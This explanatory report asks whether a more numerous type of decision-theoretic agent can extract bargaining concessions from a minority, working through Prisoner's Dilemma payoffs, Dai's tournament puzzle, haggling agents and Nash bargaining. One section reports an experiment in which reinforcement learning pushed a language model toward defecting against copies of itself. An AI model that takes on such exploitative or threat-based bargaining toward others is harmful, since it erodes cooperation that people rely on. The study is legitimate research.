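# Bargaining power from numbers among agents with different decision theories

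## The question and the argument behind it

A decision theory is a procedure for choosing an act based on what an agent knows and wants. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, which agree on most everyday choices but disagree when one agent's choice is linked to another's. Agents that follow different decision theories may share a population, and one kind may outnumber another. The question is whether the more numerous kind can use its numbers as bargaining power, so that the others accept worse terms from it than they would from an equal. The question leaves out votes, wealth and weapons. Agents meet in pairs, and the more numerous kind's only advantage is that there are more of its members elsewhere.

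The worry goes back to an online discussion in 2011. A writer called orthonormal had posed a puzzle about three-player Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent chooses as if for all its copies at once. The puzzle started from the seemingly uncontroversial premise that TDT agents will cooperate with one another in the two-player game if they can read one another's source code.

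Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on similar theories, doubted it. He thought TDT was too loosely specified for the result to follow. He also thought that in some cases a well-designed TDT agent should play a mixed strategy, choosing its act at random with fixed probabilities, rather than cooperate unconditionally with other TDT agents. It would then reach a different point on the Pareto frontier (the set of outcomes at which neither side can gain unless the other loses). He granted that two exactly alike agents will cooperate, but this requires only what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike and should therefore pick the choice that is best when everyone makes it. Nesov's doubt was about agents that are not exactly alike, since neither can assume that the other will make the same choice.

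One participant thought the agents did not need to be alike. It is enough if each can read in the other's code that it will cooperate in return for cooperation. The whole of the original worry was two tentative sentences in a different reply. The reply took Nesov to mean that TDT agents in a superior bargaining position might extract concessions from TDT agents in an inferior one, or rather that nobody could yet show rigorously that they would not. It added that in a world of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, one kind of TDT agent might hold such a position by outnumbering another.

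A disagreement followed about what "one-shot" means. One participant had not thought of a whole population playing many dilemmas among themselves as one-shot, and found it natural that other plays should make sense once the situation became "political". Orthonormal answered that whoever runs the tournament can wipe the players' memories of past meetings, as in the puzzle, so that each meeting would be one-shot and the leverage would survive. The participant replied that limiting memory does not make the game one-shot, because the game the agents are playing is still so much bigger than one Prisoner's Dilemma.

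Nobody settled the matter. *Decision Theories*, a primer that orthonormal published the following year, says that bargaining between agents with advanced decision theories might end in a fair split or in mounting threats, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each waits for the other to swerve. The primer favours the fair split, saying "we think and hope it's the former".

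### The game and its payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* credits the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the story about prisoners to Albert Tucker. The same entry has a story about caps that suits bargaining better. Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Both would most like to have two caps and least like to have none. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect).

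Each player's payoff is 3 for two caps, 2 for the cap they prefer, 1 for the cap they started with and 0 for no cap. In each cell below, the first number is Bill's payoff and the second is Rose's.

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Bill does better by defecting whatever Rose does, and the same is true for her. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither can gain by changing their choice alone. Yet both would do better if they both cooperated, because each would get 2 instead of 1.

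Bill and Rose could not do better by tossing a coin for who gets to exploit whom, because the average of 3 and 0 is 1.5, which is less than the 2 each gets when both cooperate. Independent lotteries cannot make them both better off either. For example, if each cooperates half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely and each expects 1.5. Full cooperation is on the Pareto frontier, and any departure from it that favours one side leaves the other worse off.

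Suppose many such agents form one large population and meet at random. A majority type has share m of the population, and a minority type has share 1 − m. An agent of either type meets a majority member with probability m. If m is 0.9, nine in ten of a minority member's encounters are cross-type encounters, meaning encounters with the other type, compared with one in ten of a majority member's.

Whether encounters in such a population count as one-shot depends on two things that an agent can carry from one encounter to the next, memory and payoff, which the 2011 dispute conflated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a player in a repeated game can use its current move to reward or punish the other player's earlier moves, and so give the other a reason to cooperate later. Wiping memories prevents this. But an agent that remembers none of its thousand encounters may still care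 about its total payoff over all of them, and then it has reason to ask which way of playing makes that total highest.

One-shot agents meet once and carry over neither memories nor payoffs. Repeated agents meet again, or add up payoffs over many encounters. By this definition, orthonormal was right that having many other players around does not by itself turn an agent's single meeting into a repeated game. The other participant was also right that an agent that forgets past encounters is still not one-shot if it plays for its total payoff.

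### How agents with different decision theories choose

Defection is better whatever the other player does, but an agent may still have reason to cooperate if the other's choice is correlated with its own. Suppose an agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability a if the agent cooperates and with probability b if the agent defects. Cooperating then yields 2a on average, and defecting yields 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b, so cooperating is better exactly when a − b is greater than 1/2. The main decision theories disagree about which probabilities an agent should use for a and b.

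An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal consequences. In a one-shot game, its choice has no physical effect on the other agent's simultaneous choice. It therefore sets a equal to b, the difference is zero, and it defects. It defects even against a copy of itself, as *Decision Theories* points out, and even if it could prove that the two decisions will be identical. Repeated play can change this, since an act in one round may cause the other agent to act differently in later rounds.

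An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had performed. It treats a and b as ordinary conditional probabilities. If the other party makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. The difference is 0.6, so the agent cooperates. At 70% the difference is only 0.4, so it defects.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) compares problem cases for each of these theories. The case for CDT is Newcomb's Problem. A predictor with a perfect record has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. The contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so the CDT agent takes both boxes and gets a thousand dollars. The EDT agent takes only the closed box and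 gets a million.

EDT's awkward case involves chewing gum. In an invented medical study, 90% of people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, against 10% of those who do not. It then turns out that a gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, and that gum actually protects. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die and 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. To learn that one has chewed gum is still terrible news, so EDT seems to advise against it, even though chewing lowers everyone's risk. (Some defenders of EDT argue that their agent would chew after all. The same defence, its proponents believe, has the agent take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.)

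TDT is Yudkowsky's attempt to get both cases right. His summary in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". That includes the output of every other instance or simulation of the computation. A TDT agent takes one box because the predictor's forecast depends on that output, and chews gum because the gene does not.

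In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a TDT agent sets a and b by working out what the other player would do if the agent's own procedure returned "cooperate" and if it returned "defect", respectively. Against an exact copy, a is 1 and b is 0, so the agent cooperates. Against DefectBot, a program that always defects, both are 0, so the agent defects.

TDT is closely related to updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai puts the reader in the place of an algorithm that has its own source code and a record of everything it has observed, and must choose an output. A UDT agent asks which policy would be best, on average, for all possible versions of itself to follow. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky has defended with Nate Soares, belongs to the same family. The differences between these theories matter little for what follows, so this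 report calls them all "logical decision theories" (LDT). An LDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of every copy of its procedure.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist and critic of the family, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's account is wrong. He cites the field's standard view that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. If that view is right, getting the million does not show that one chose rationally. But the bargaining question does not depend on this dispute, because it concerns what agents of these kinds would do to one another if they existed, whether or not they are rational.

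The question does need a notion of type. A type is a set of agents that run the same decision procedure, or procedures close enough that each agent treats the others' choices as varying with its own. As in Nesov's case, two agents can both be TDT agents in a loose sense and still belong to different types, if their versions of TDT differ so much that their choices are no longer linked.

In its purest form, the worry does not apply to CDT agents. In a one-shot encounter, a CDT agent defects whatever terms anyone proposes, and an LDT agent that predicts this also defects, so they have nothing to bargain over. Bargaining becomes possible when both sides could cooperate on the right terms, and there is then more than one way to cooperate.

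### What a concession looks like

Suppose Bill belongs to the majority and Rose to the minority. Rose hands over her cap for certain, while Bill keeps his with probability q. Bill's expected payoff is 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, and Rose's is 2(1 − q) = 2 − 2q. If they don't agree on terms, both defect and each gets 1.

| Terms | Majority member | Minority member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (q = 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
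| q = 1/4 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| q = 1/2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| q = 3/4 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Breakdown | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A concession is any set of terms in a cross-type encounter that gives one side less than it would get if both cooperated. Here every q above zero is a concession by Rose. Up to q = 1/2 she does at least as well as under breakdown, so she has a reason to grant a majority's demand for a quarter or a third. Above 1/2 she is better off refusing.

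Concessions of this kind are wasteful but not necessarily unstable. Whenever Bill gains q, Rose loses 2q. A benevolent planner would therefore set q to zero, but Bill is not one, and no other arrangement would give him 2.25 and leave Rose with more than 1.5. These concessions are the mixed strategies on the Pareto frontier that Nesov had in mind, and efficiency does not determine which of them is fair.

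In 1951 the American economist Neil Chamberlain defined one party's bargaining power as what it costs the other to disagree on that party's terms, relative to what it costs the other to agree. To measure Bill's power over Rose, we can count each cost as the payoff she loses relative to mutual cooperation, which gives her 2. Disagreement leaves her with 1, a loss of 1, and agreement leaves her with 2 − 2q, a loss of 2q. Disagreeing therefore costs her twice as much as agreeing at q = 1/4, and the same amount at q = 1/2.

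Rose can run the same calculation on Bill. If she is the one who keeps her cap a quarter of the time, he would lose twice as much by disagreeing as by agreeing. Applying Chamberlain's measure to one party alone therefore doesn't show which of the two is stronger. The game is symmetrical, and within a single encounter each side can ask for exactly what the other can. For the majority to have leverage, meaning an advantage that moves the agreed terms in its holder's favour, something from the rest of the population has to affect the bargain.

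### The five premises

The 2011 remark came without an argument for how numbers would enter. An argument that would do the job needs five premises.

1. **Recognition.** Agents can tell types apart. A majority member knows, when it meets another agent, whether that agent belongs to the majority or to the minority.
2. **Unity.** The members of a type act together. What one majority member does in cross-type encounters, all of them do, and likewise for the minority.
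3. **Unequal cost.** Breakdown costs a minority member more than it costs a majority member.
4. **Leverage.** That difference in cost moves the terms in favour of the side that loses less.
5. **Threat.** The minority believes the majority's threat to defect unless it gets its terms, and has no way to neutralise that threat.

If all five premises hold, the minority makes a concession in cross-type encounters. The premises do not determine the size of the concession, but the payoffs limit it to q = 1/2, because a minority member would prefer breakdown to any larger concession.

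Recognition lets the majority have two policies, one for its own members and one for outsiders. Without it, a majority member that defects a quarter of the time would also defect against its own type, and would do worse in most of its encounters. In the 2011 setting, recognition comes from access to source code.

Under Unity, many separate agents act something like a bloc. Bill alone cannot threaten Rose with much, because he is only one of many agents she might have met. But if nine agents in ten use his procedure, its output determines how nearly all her possible partners would treat her. Unity also applies to the minority: Rose's answer to Bill is every other minority member's answer too, so the majority cannot deal with them one at a time.

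The numbers enter the argument through the premise that a breakdown between the types hurts the minority more. With m at 0.9, a breakdown affects nine in ten of a minority member's encounters and one in ten of a majority member's. The premise relies on a step from how often each side faces a breakdown to how much it has to lose, and the dispute over "one-shot" concerns that step.

Leverage is the premise that, in this case, the party with less to lose from a failed deal gets more of the gains. This isn't true of all bargaining. Two parties with unequal amounts to lose may still split the gains evenly, either because they follow a custom or principle of equal division or because their procedures give the inequality no weight.

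The last premise concerns how the majority gets its larger share. Suppose its policy is to cooperate three times in four with any minority member who cooperates for certain, and to defect against any who does not. Carrying out the threat would also leave a majority member worse off, with 1 instead of the 2.25 it would get from the terms on offer or the 2 it would get from plain cooperation. The minority has to believe that the majority would defect anyway, and must have no policy of its own that would make the threat not worth issuing. Rose then expects 1.5 if she cooperates and 1 if she does not, so she hands over her cap.

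## What makes agents act as one type

Recognition and Unity both depend on what it means for agents to be of the same type. It can mean that they run the same code, that their choices are correlated, or that they can recognise one another. These properties often occur together, but none guarantees the others. Unity requires correlated choices and Recognition requires agents to know what kind of agent they are facing, so shared code alone is not enough for either.

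Two copies of a program may behave differently if they observe different things. Suppose Bill and Rose run the same program, and each learns only whether they belong to the larger or the smaller group. The program could contain a rule that has Bill keep his cap a quarter of the time while Rose always hands hers over. But a UDT program would not choose this rule, because it picks the rule with the best average result, and every encounter between the groups puts one agent in Bill's position and one in Rose's. If Bill keeps his cap with probability q, their average payoff is (2 + q + 2 − 2q)/2 = 2 − q/2, which is highest when q is zero. Two groups that differ only in size and run the same updateless program will therefore cooperate fully, so the worry arises only between groups whose procedures differ.

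Agents with different code can also make correlated choices, just as two makes of calculator give the same answer to the same sum. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the correlation comes from the abstract computation, which can be written in different ways. How far two programs can differ before their choices stop being correlated is an open question. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, hopes that the correlation will survive even large differences, as long as both programs use something close to UDT. Otherwise, he points out, the claim that UDT agents cooperate with each other would have little practical use, since there is no reason for them all to have the same source code. One commenter expected cooperation based on similarity to be fragile enough that small changes in code could destroy it. Agents that can read each other's code can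 also cooperate without being similar.

An agent can recognise another without their choices being correlated. An agent that reads DefectBot's code knows what it is facing and that DefectBot's choice is unrelated to its own. A CDT agent may recognise a perfect copy of itself and still defect. Agents' choices may also be correlated when none of them can tell, in a given encounter, whether the other party is of their own type, as in Dai's puzzle about a hidden CDT agent.

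### When agents can expect identical choices

Although Nesov had doubts about TDT agents that are not exactly alike, he accepted that two such agents may expect identical choices if swapping them leaves the game unchanged. The swap has to cover both their places in the game and their places in each other's utility functions, which describe what each agent wants.

If Bill and Rose swap only their places, each starts with the cap they prefer, and they have no reason to trade. If they swap their wants as well, Bill has a red cap and prefers blue, and Rose has a blue cap and prefers red. This is the original game with the names exchanged, so the payoff table is the same. Agents with different goals can therefore meet Nesov's condition. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples can meet it if the game offers each the same amounts of what it wants.

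But agents with different goals may not meet it. Suppose Rose hardly cares which cap she has, so an exchange is worth only 1.2 to her instead of 2. She is still in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because she prefers two caps to an exchange, an exchange to no deal, and no deal to losing her cap. Swapping her with Bill would now change the game, though.

Suppose also that each expects the other to make the same choice 90% of the time. Bill expects 1.8 if he cooperates and 1.2 if he defects, so he cooperates. Rose expects 1.08 if she cooperates and 1.2 if she defects, so she defects. They applied the same procedure to the same estimate and made opposite choices, so the estimate was wrong. They may still be able to cooperate by reading each other's code, but neither can assume that the other will make the same choice.

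Even in a symmetrical game, it has to be clear which of Bill's options corresponds to which of Rose's. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* and the discussion beneath it concern when two games count as the same, which depends on what we want a relabelling to preserve. If two players win by pressing different buttons, we can swap the labels on one player's buttons and get a game that they win by pressing buttons with the same label. Whether two copies "choose alike" then depends on the labels. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem, because matching Bill's cooperation with Rose's defection would change the payoffs, which leaves only one way to match their options.

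Nesov's condition is easy to meet within a type and harder to meet between types. Any two majority members can change places, including in their encounters with the minority, because they want the same things for themselves and face the same opponents. This supports Unity. A majority member and a minority member may not be interchangeable, and if they are not, the two types' choices can differ.

### A defector that nobody recognises

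Dai's puzzle concerns a type that has Unity but not Recognition. Ninety-nine LDT agents and one CDT agent play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and nobody knows which opponent is the CDT agent. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats the case as a challenge to the claim that LDT handles every fair problem that CDT handles, and some that CDT doesn't.

Suppose each agent meets every other agent once, with the same payoffs as Bill and Rose. An LDT agent knows that the other 98 LDT agents will choose as it does. If it cooperates, it gets 2 from each of them and nothing from the CDT agent, or 196 in all. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1 from each of its 99 opponents. So it cooperates, and the CDT agent defects against all 99 LDT agents and gets 297.

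| What the LDT agents do | Each LDT agent gets | The CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 196 | 297 |
| Defect against everyone | 99 | 99 |
| Defect only against the CDT agent | 197 | 99 |

The last row is possible only if the LDT agents can recognise the CDT agent. Each of them would gain one point from recognising it, but the CDT agent would lose 198.

Adding up the payoffs makes the comparison easier, but the puzzle does not depend on it. An LDT agent that meets just one randomly chosen opponent expects about 1.98 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it still cooperates.

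Rose had no reason to accept terms worse than breakdown, but here each LDT agent gets 0 from its encounter with the CDT agent. It accepts this because it can avoid that outcome only by also defecting against its own type.

Whether this is worth it depends on how often LDT agents meet one another. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Let p be the probability that an LDT agent's opponent is also an LDT agent. If the LDT agents cooperate, each expects pR + (1 − p)S. If they defect, each gets P. Cooperating pays when

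p > (P − S)/(R − S).

With R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/2. With 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent, p is 98/99, far above the threshold. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator doesn't appear in the formula, so how much the CDT agent gains at the LDT agents' expense doesn't affect what they should do.

Dai first posed the puzzle with two TDT agents and one CDT agent, two of whom are drawn at random to play a single game. TDT agents make up two thirds of the group, but a TDT agent is equally likely to face either kind of opponent because no agent plays against itself. At our payoffs, a TDT agent expects 1 if it cooperates (half of 2 plus half of 0) and 1 if it defects. This puts the case exactly at the threshold, so TDT agents have no reason to prefer either choice. Dai's own payoffs were 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 6 and 0 for the defector and cooperator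 when only one defects. These lower the threshold to 1/5. The TDT agents then expect 2.5 from cooperating, and the CDT agent gets 6 from either one it meets.

The puzzle matters to Dai because one of the main arguments for LDT is that agents with other decision theories would want to adopt it, and the CDT agent seems to have a good reason not to. An LDT agent in its place among the ninety-nine would get 198 instead of 297.

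### Why the smaller group does better

Yudkowsky's reply introduces LDT-Prime, an agent with a slightly different logical decision theory that doesn't see its choices as correlated with those of the other LDT agents. Put in the CDT agent's place, LDT-Prime also defects and gets 297. Unlike a CDT agent, it gets the million in Newcomb's Problem. Yudkowsky concludes that the advantage doesn't come from anything particular to CDT.

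This seems right, and it brings the puzzle closer to the question of majority and minority. Suppose there are many LDT-Prime agents, which move in step with one another but not with the LDT agents, and that nobody can tell the two types apart. Each type must choose a single policy towards everyone it meets. If a type has share s of a large population, each of its members expects the following:

| | The other type cooperates | The other type defects |
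|---|---|---|
| Own type cooperates | 2 | 2s |
| Own type defects | 3 − 2s | 1 |

In both columns, cooperating is better exactly when s is greater than 1/2. The majority therefore cooperates with everyone and the minority defects against everyone, and neither can do better by changing its policy. If the majority makes up 90% of the population, its members get 1.8 on average and the minority's get 2.8. Without Recognition, being more numerous is a disadvantage, because most of the harm from defecting falls on the majority, whichever group defects.

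A commenter on Dai's post gave the same explanation in words. If two groups enter a tournament and each chooses the strategy that maximises its own average score, the much smaller group will do better. Dai objected that the puzzle is not symmetrical, since a TDT agent gains no advantage from being outnumbered by two CDT agents. This is true because CDT agents ignore the link between their choices and defect whatever their numbers. But when both groups take account of such links, as LDT and LDT-Prime do, the smaller one has the advantage.

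Dai also objected that the explanation treats TDT agents as if they cared about one another, when a TDT agent would exploit another if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. The table doesn't require them to care, because each member considers only its own expected payoff, knowing that the others will make the same choice.

The advantage is hard to acquire on purpose. An LDT agent that considered rewriting itself as LDT-Prime, so that it could defect unnoticed, would reason that the others will make the same change for the same reason, so it does better to stay as it is. Dai makes the same argument about UDT agents. Similarly, if many small groups all defect because they are small, their shared reasoning may link them into one large group, which would do better to cooperate.

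LDT-Prime must also be fairly sure that it is not linked to the majority. Suppose it is a single agent among many LDT agents and assigns probability r to their choices following its own. Cooperating gives it 2 either way. Defecting gives it 1 if they follow and 3 if they don't, for an average of 3 − 2r, so it should defect only if r is less than 1/2.

A majority with access to source code, as in the original worry, doesn't have to tolerate hidden defectors. But it then relies on Recognition to remove a disadvantage before its numbers can give it any leverage.

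### Whether the contest is fair

Yudkowsky also argued that the tournament is unfair to LDT agents. He imagines a CDT agent and an LDT agent who each find a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega, a perfect predictor, bombed an orphanage if the LDT algorithm's output would be to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the bill. The CDT agent takes it, saying that Omega has already left and that anyone could have taken the money. The CDT agent thinks they both had the same opportunity, but the LDT agent thinks they didn't, because the orphanage would have been bombed only if the LDT agent was going to take the bill.

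The tournament resembles this story because an LDT agent that defects brings about 98 other defections. Yudkowsky notes that the original version is slightly uneven in another way, because the CDT agent faces 99 LDT agents while each LDT agent faces 98 LDT agents and the CDT agent. He corrects for this by imagining one agent of each kind playing against the same 98 LDT agents. At our payoffs, the LDT agent would then get 196 and the CDT agent 294, so the uneven matchups account for hardly any of the gap.

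He nevertheless conceded that even the orphanage story, taken at face value, technically refutes the claim that LDT agents come out ahead on a strictly larger class of fair problems. He also agreed that the tournament seems like a natural situation in which a CDT agent could do better.

The charge of unfairness matters for ranking decision theories, but it doesn't help a majority that has to live among such agents. The tournament is "unfair" to LDT agents because so many of the other players choose the same way they do. This is normal in a population with a majority and a minority, and it affects the majority more.

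Jaime Sevilla Molina, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, denied that the LDT agents lose, because by his count they get 198 by cooperating and would get only 100 by defecting. (The figures above differ slightly because they count 98 LDT opponents and one CDT opponent.) He thought the situation would change if agents cared only about outscoring the CDT agent. LDT agents would then have no way to win, since they would score less than the CDT agent by cooperating and only tie with it by defecting. Sevilla Molina is right that an LDT agent makes the best of its situation. But the CDT agent still gets more, and Dai asked whether it has any reason to change.

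Another commenter thought the puzzle was not a serious problem for TDT or UDT, because it is always an advantage if others think they are correlated with you and you know they are not. The commenter compared this to knowing you can get away with cheating when everyone else thinks they can't. Someone else made a similar point about agents that can trick others about their code. Dai answered that nobody is tricked, because everyone knows the population includes a CDT agent and is uncertain to the right degree about whether they have met it.

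Dai's answer holds in the case of 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent. Each LDT agent is right to give each opponent a 98/99 chance of being LDT. The CDT agent benefits because the others know that one opponent is CDT but can't tell which, so they can't treat it differently.

Nor does it always pay to pass for a member of the other group. If LDT agents made up only 40% of a large population, they would expect 0.8 from cooperating and would defect instead. A CDT agent that looked like one of them would get 1, the same as everyone else. Hiding helps only if the group one hides in is large enough to cooperate. (LDT agents above the threshold might also defect on purpose, to discourage CDT agents from joining the population, but this is a threat and raises the questions that the fifth premise is about.)

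### Agents that lower their demands at different speeds

In the comments on Dai's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, argued that no decision theory can do best in every game. In Chicken, any sensible agent swerves when it faces a rock that always goes straight. When the same agent faces a copy of itself, the two need a symmetric solution, perhaps tossing a shared coin to decide who swerves. The rock therefore does better against the agent than the agent does against its copy, but it would be odd to conclude that one should be a rock. Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory, so the example doesn't raise his question of whether a CDT agent has reason to become more like a UDT agent.

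In Kosoy's own proposal, agents haggle. The proposal belongs to a research programme called infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's hypotheses may leave parts of the world unspecified and the agent plans for the worst case. Each agent starts by trying to get the highest payoff the game allows and gradually lowers its demand. When a group can guarantee its members what they currently demand, it fixes its strategy, and the remaining agents continue to lower their demands. How fast an agent lowers its demand depends on its prior (the initial weights it gives to different hypotheses), how much it discounts the future, and perhaps other features of its learning algorithm.

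A simplified version with Bill and Rose shows how the speed at which they lower their demands affects the terms. Both start by demanding 3 and come down at a steady rate. If they come down equally fast, both reach 2, and they can both cooperate. If Rose comes down twice as fast as Bill, their demands become compatible when hers is 1.5 and his is 2.25, which are the terms at q = 1/4. If she comes down more than four times as fast, she reaches 1 before their demands are compatible. She can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so she goes no lower, and Bill's best response is to defect as well.

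This follows the pattern Kosoy describes for the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agents are similar enough, one always cooperates and the other cooperates at least some of the time, and the first still does better than it would under mutual defection. If they are too different, both may defect.

In Dai's three-player game, identical haggling agents all cooperate. If two agents lower their demands at the same pace and the third does so much more slowly, the two may cooperate while the third defects. If all three move at very different speeds, all may defect. Kosoy had first suggested that haggling agents would converge on Pareto-efficient outcomes. While writing out these cases, she realised that some of her earlier claims were wrong and corrected them.

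Kosoy thinks a CDT agent that could choose its own learning algorithm could switch to at least one haggling variant without doing worse in the three-player game. Dai found her treatment of the game plausible, provided that the mathematics works out. He also asked how an agent should choose its prior, and said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice were arbitrary. Kosoy answered that the prior is subjective, because agents with different priors do well in different worlds and none does best in all of them.

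If Kosoy's account is right, an agent can win a concession from another of the same general kind through patience, not numbers. In the three-player case, the two agents that lower their demands faster are the majority, and they get the worse result. A majority would benefit only if its size made it slower to lower its demands, and nothing in her account makes this happen. Slowness is also risky. When all the agents can learn how fast to lower their demands, she expects something like Chicken, in which a hard bargainer does well against a soft one. CDT agents that learn this way might sometimes crash, with neither side giving way.

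### Training can change a type

So far each agent has had a fixed decision theory, but decision theories need not be fixed. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a large language model, by reinforcement learning. This method makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earn a high reward. In each training scenario, the model chose whether to cooperate with a copy of itself. The payoffs were those of Bill and Rose, with one point subtracted from each payoff.

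The model wrote 16 responses to each scenario at every step. The researchers graded each response by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. When some responses cooperate and others defect, each defector scores 17/15 of a point more than each cooperator, whatever the proportions. Training therefore favours defection, even though all 16 would score higher if they all cooperated than if they all defected. Like the CDT agent among the ninety-nine, a response gains by defecting while the others' choices stay the same.

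After the training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against one's twin, it answered yes in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with none before.

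All copies of a trained model change together, so a type can move towards another decision theory without any member breaking away. If the change makes the copies defect against one another, the type stays the same size but loses the internal cooperation that made its size useful. The experiment doesn't establish how likely this is in practice. The researchers chose a very simple environment in which the effect would be easy to observe, and they think the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier in more general multi-agent training. They also think developers might easily override it by training a model towards the decision theory they want.

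## What a breakdown costs each side

Suppose the majority has Recognition and Unity. Its numbers then give it bargaining power only if Unequal cost (a breakdown hurts a minority member more than a majority member) and Leverage (this difference changes the terms of the deal) also hold. The calculations below test both premises and are original unless a source is named.

### Per encounter, per member and per type

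In a population of 900 majority agents and 100 minority agents, where each agent meets one randomly chosen partner per round, about 90 encounters per round are cross-type. A breakdown in any of these leaves each side with 1 instead of 2.

| Cost of breakdown | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Per cross-type encounter | 1 | 1 |
| Per member, per round | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Per type, per round | 90 | 90 |

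The middle row is unequal because the minority has a ninth as many members as the majority, so each of them has nine times as many cross-type encounters. The other two rows would be equal whatever the shares, since every cross-type encounter involves one agent from each side. So Unequal cost is true if we count per member and false if we count per encounter or per type.

The majority's size also reduces what it can win. At q = 1/2, the largest concession Rose has any reason to grant, Bill gains 0.5 per cross-type encounter compared with full cooperation, but he has so few of these encounters that his average rises by only 0.05 per round. Rose loses 1 per cross-type encounter, which averages 0.9 per round. The majority as a whole gains 45 per round and the minority loses 90, so half of what the minority loses benefits no one.

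A majority member therefore has little to lose from a breakdown and little to gain from a hard bargain. It could win half as much as it could lose (0.05 against 0.1), the same ratio as in a single encounter (0.5 against 1). Chamberlain's measure of bargaining power doesn't change either, because meeting the other type more often multiplies the costs of disagreeing and agreeing by the same number.

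Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe a rule that turns this comparison into a prediction. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed it in 1930 for two parties with incompatible demands. Each party divides what it would gain if the other gave way by what it would lose if neither did. The party with the lower ratio has less reason to hold out, so it concedes. (The chapter prints the inequality the other way round, but only this direction leads to the conclusion it goes on to draw.)

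Suppose Bill demands the terms at q = 1/4 and Rose proposes full cooperation. If Rose gives way, Bill gets 2.25 instead of 2, a gain of 0.25. If neither gives way, he gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. His ratio of gain to loss is 1/4. Rose would gain 0.5 if Bill gave way and lose 0.5 if neither did, so her ratio is 1. Bill concedes because his ratio is lower. Per round, his gain and loss become 0.025 and 0.1, and hers become 0.45 and 0.45, so the ratios don't change.

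### How the shares cancel

Zeuthen's rule favours the proposal with the larger product of gains over breakdown, so it leads to the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises this product. Bill's gain is 1 + q and Rose's is 1 − 2q. Their product falls from 1 at q = 0 to 0.625 at q = 1/4 and 0 at q = 1/2, so the solution is full cooperation, at q = 0.

Now suppose one-shot agents settle the terms before they know whom they will meet. A majority member will have a cross-type encounter with probability 1 − m, and a minority member with probability m. Encounters inside a type turn out the same with or without a deal, so they don't affect anyone's gain. The product of expected gains is

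(1 − m)(1 + q) × m(1 − 2q) = m(1 − m) × (1 + q)(1 − 2q).

The shares appear only in the factor m(1 − m), which is 0.09 for a 90% majority and doesn't depend on q. It makes every product smaller without changing which is largest. (If two agents bargain only once they have met, the shares don't come in at all.)

The agents' attitude to risk doesn't change this. They may value the step from 0 to 1 more than the step from 1 to 2, but as long as they maximise expected utility, a majority member's gain is still 1 − m times whatever a cross-type deal is worth to it. Two types with different attitudes to risk may agree on unequal terms, but the terms will be the same at 50% as at 90%. The cancellation assumes that the two parties' gains carry equal weight. Whether numbers could make the weights unequal is a question about bargaining by the whole population at once.

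Nash's bargaining solution is deliberately independent of the scale of each party's utilities. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) starts from the fact that utilities represent only a person's preferences among outcomes and lotteries, which stay the same if all of that person's utilities are doubled. Setting the utility of breakdown to zero fixes the zero point of each party's scale but not its unit, so a solution that depended on the unit would depend on something arbitrary. For a one-shot agent, a smaller chance of meeting the other type has exactly the same effect as a change of unit.

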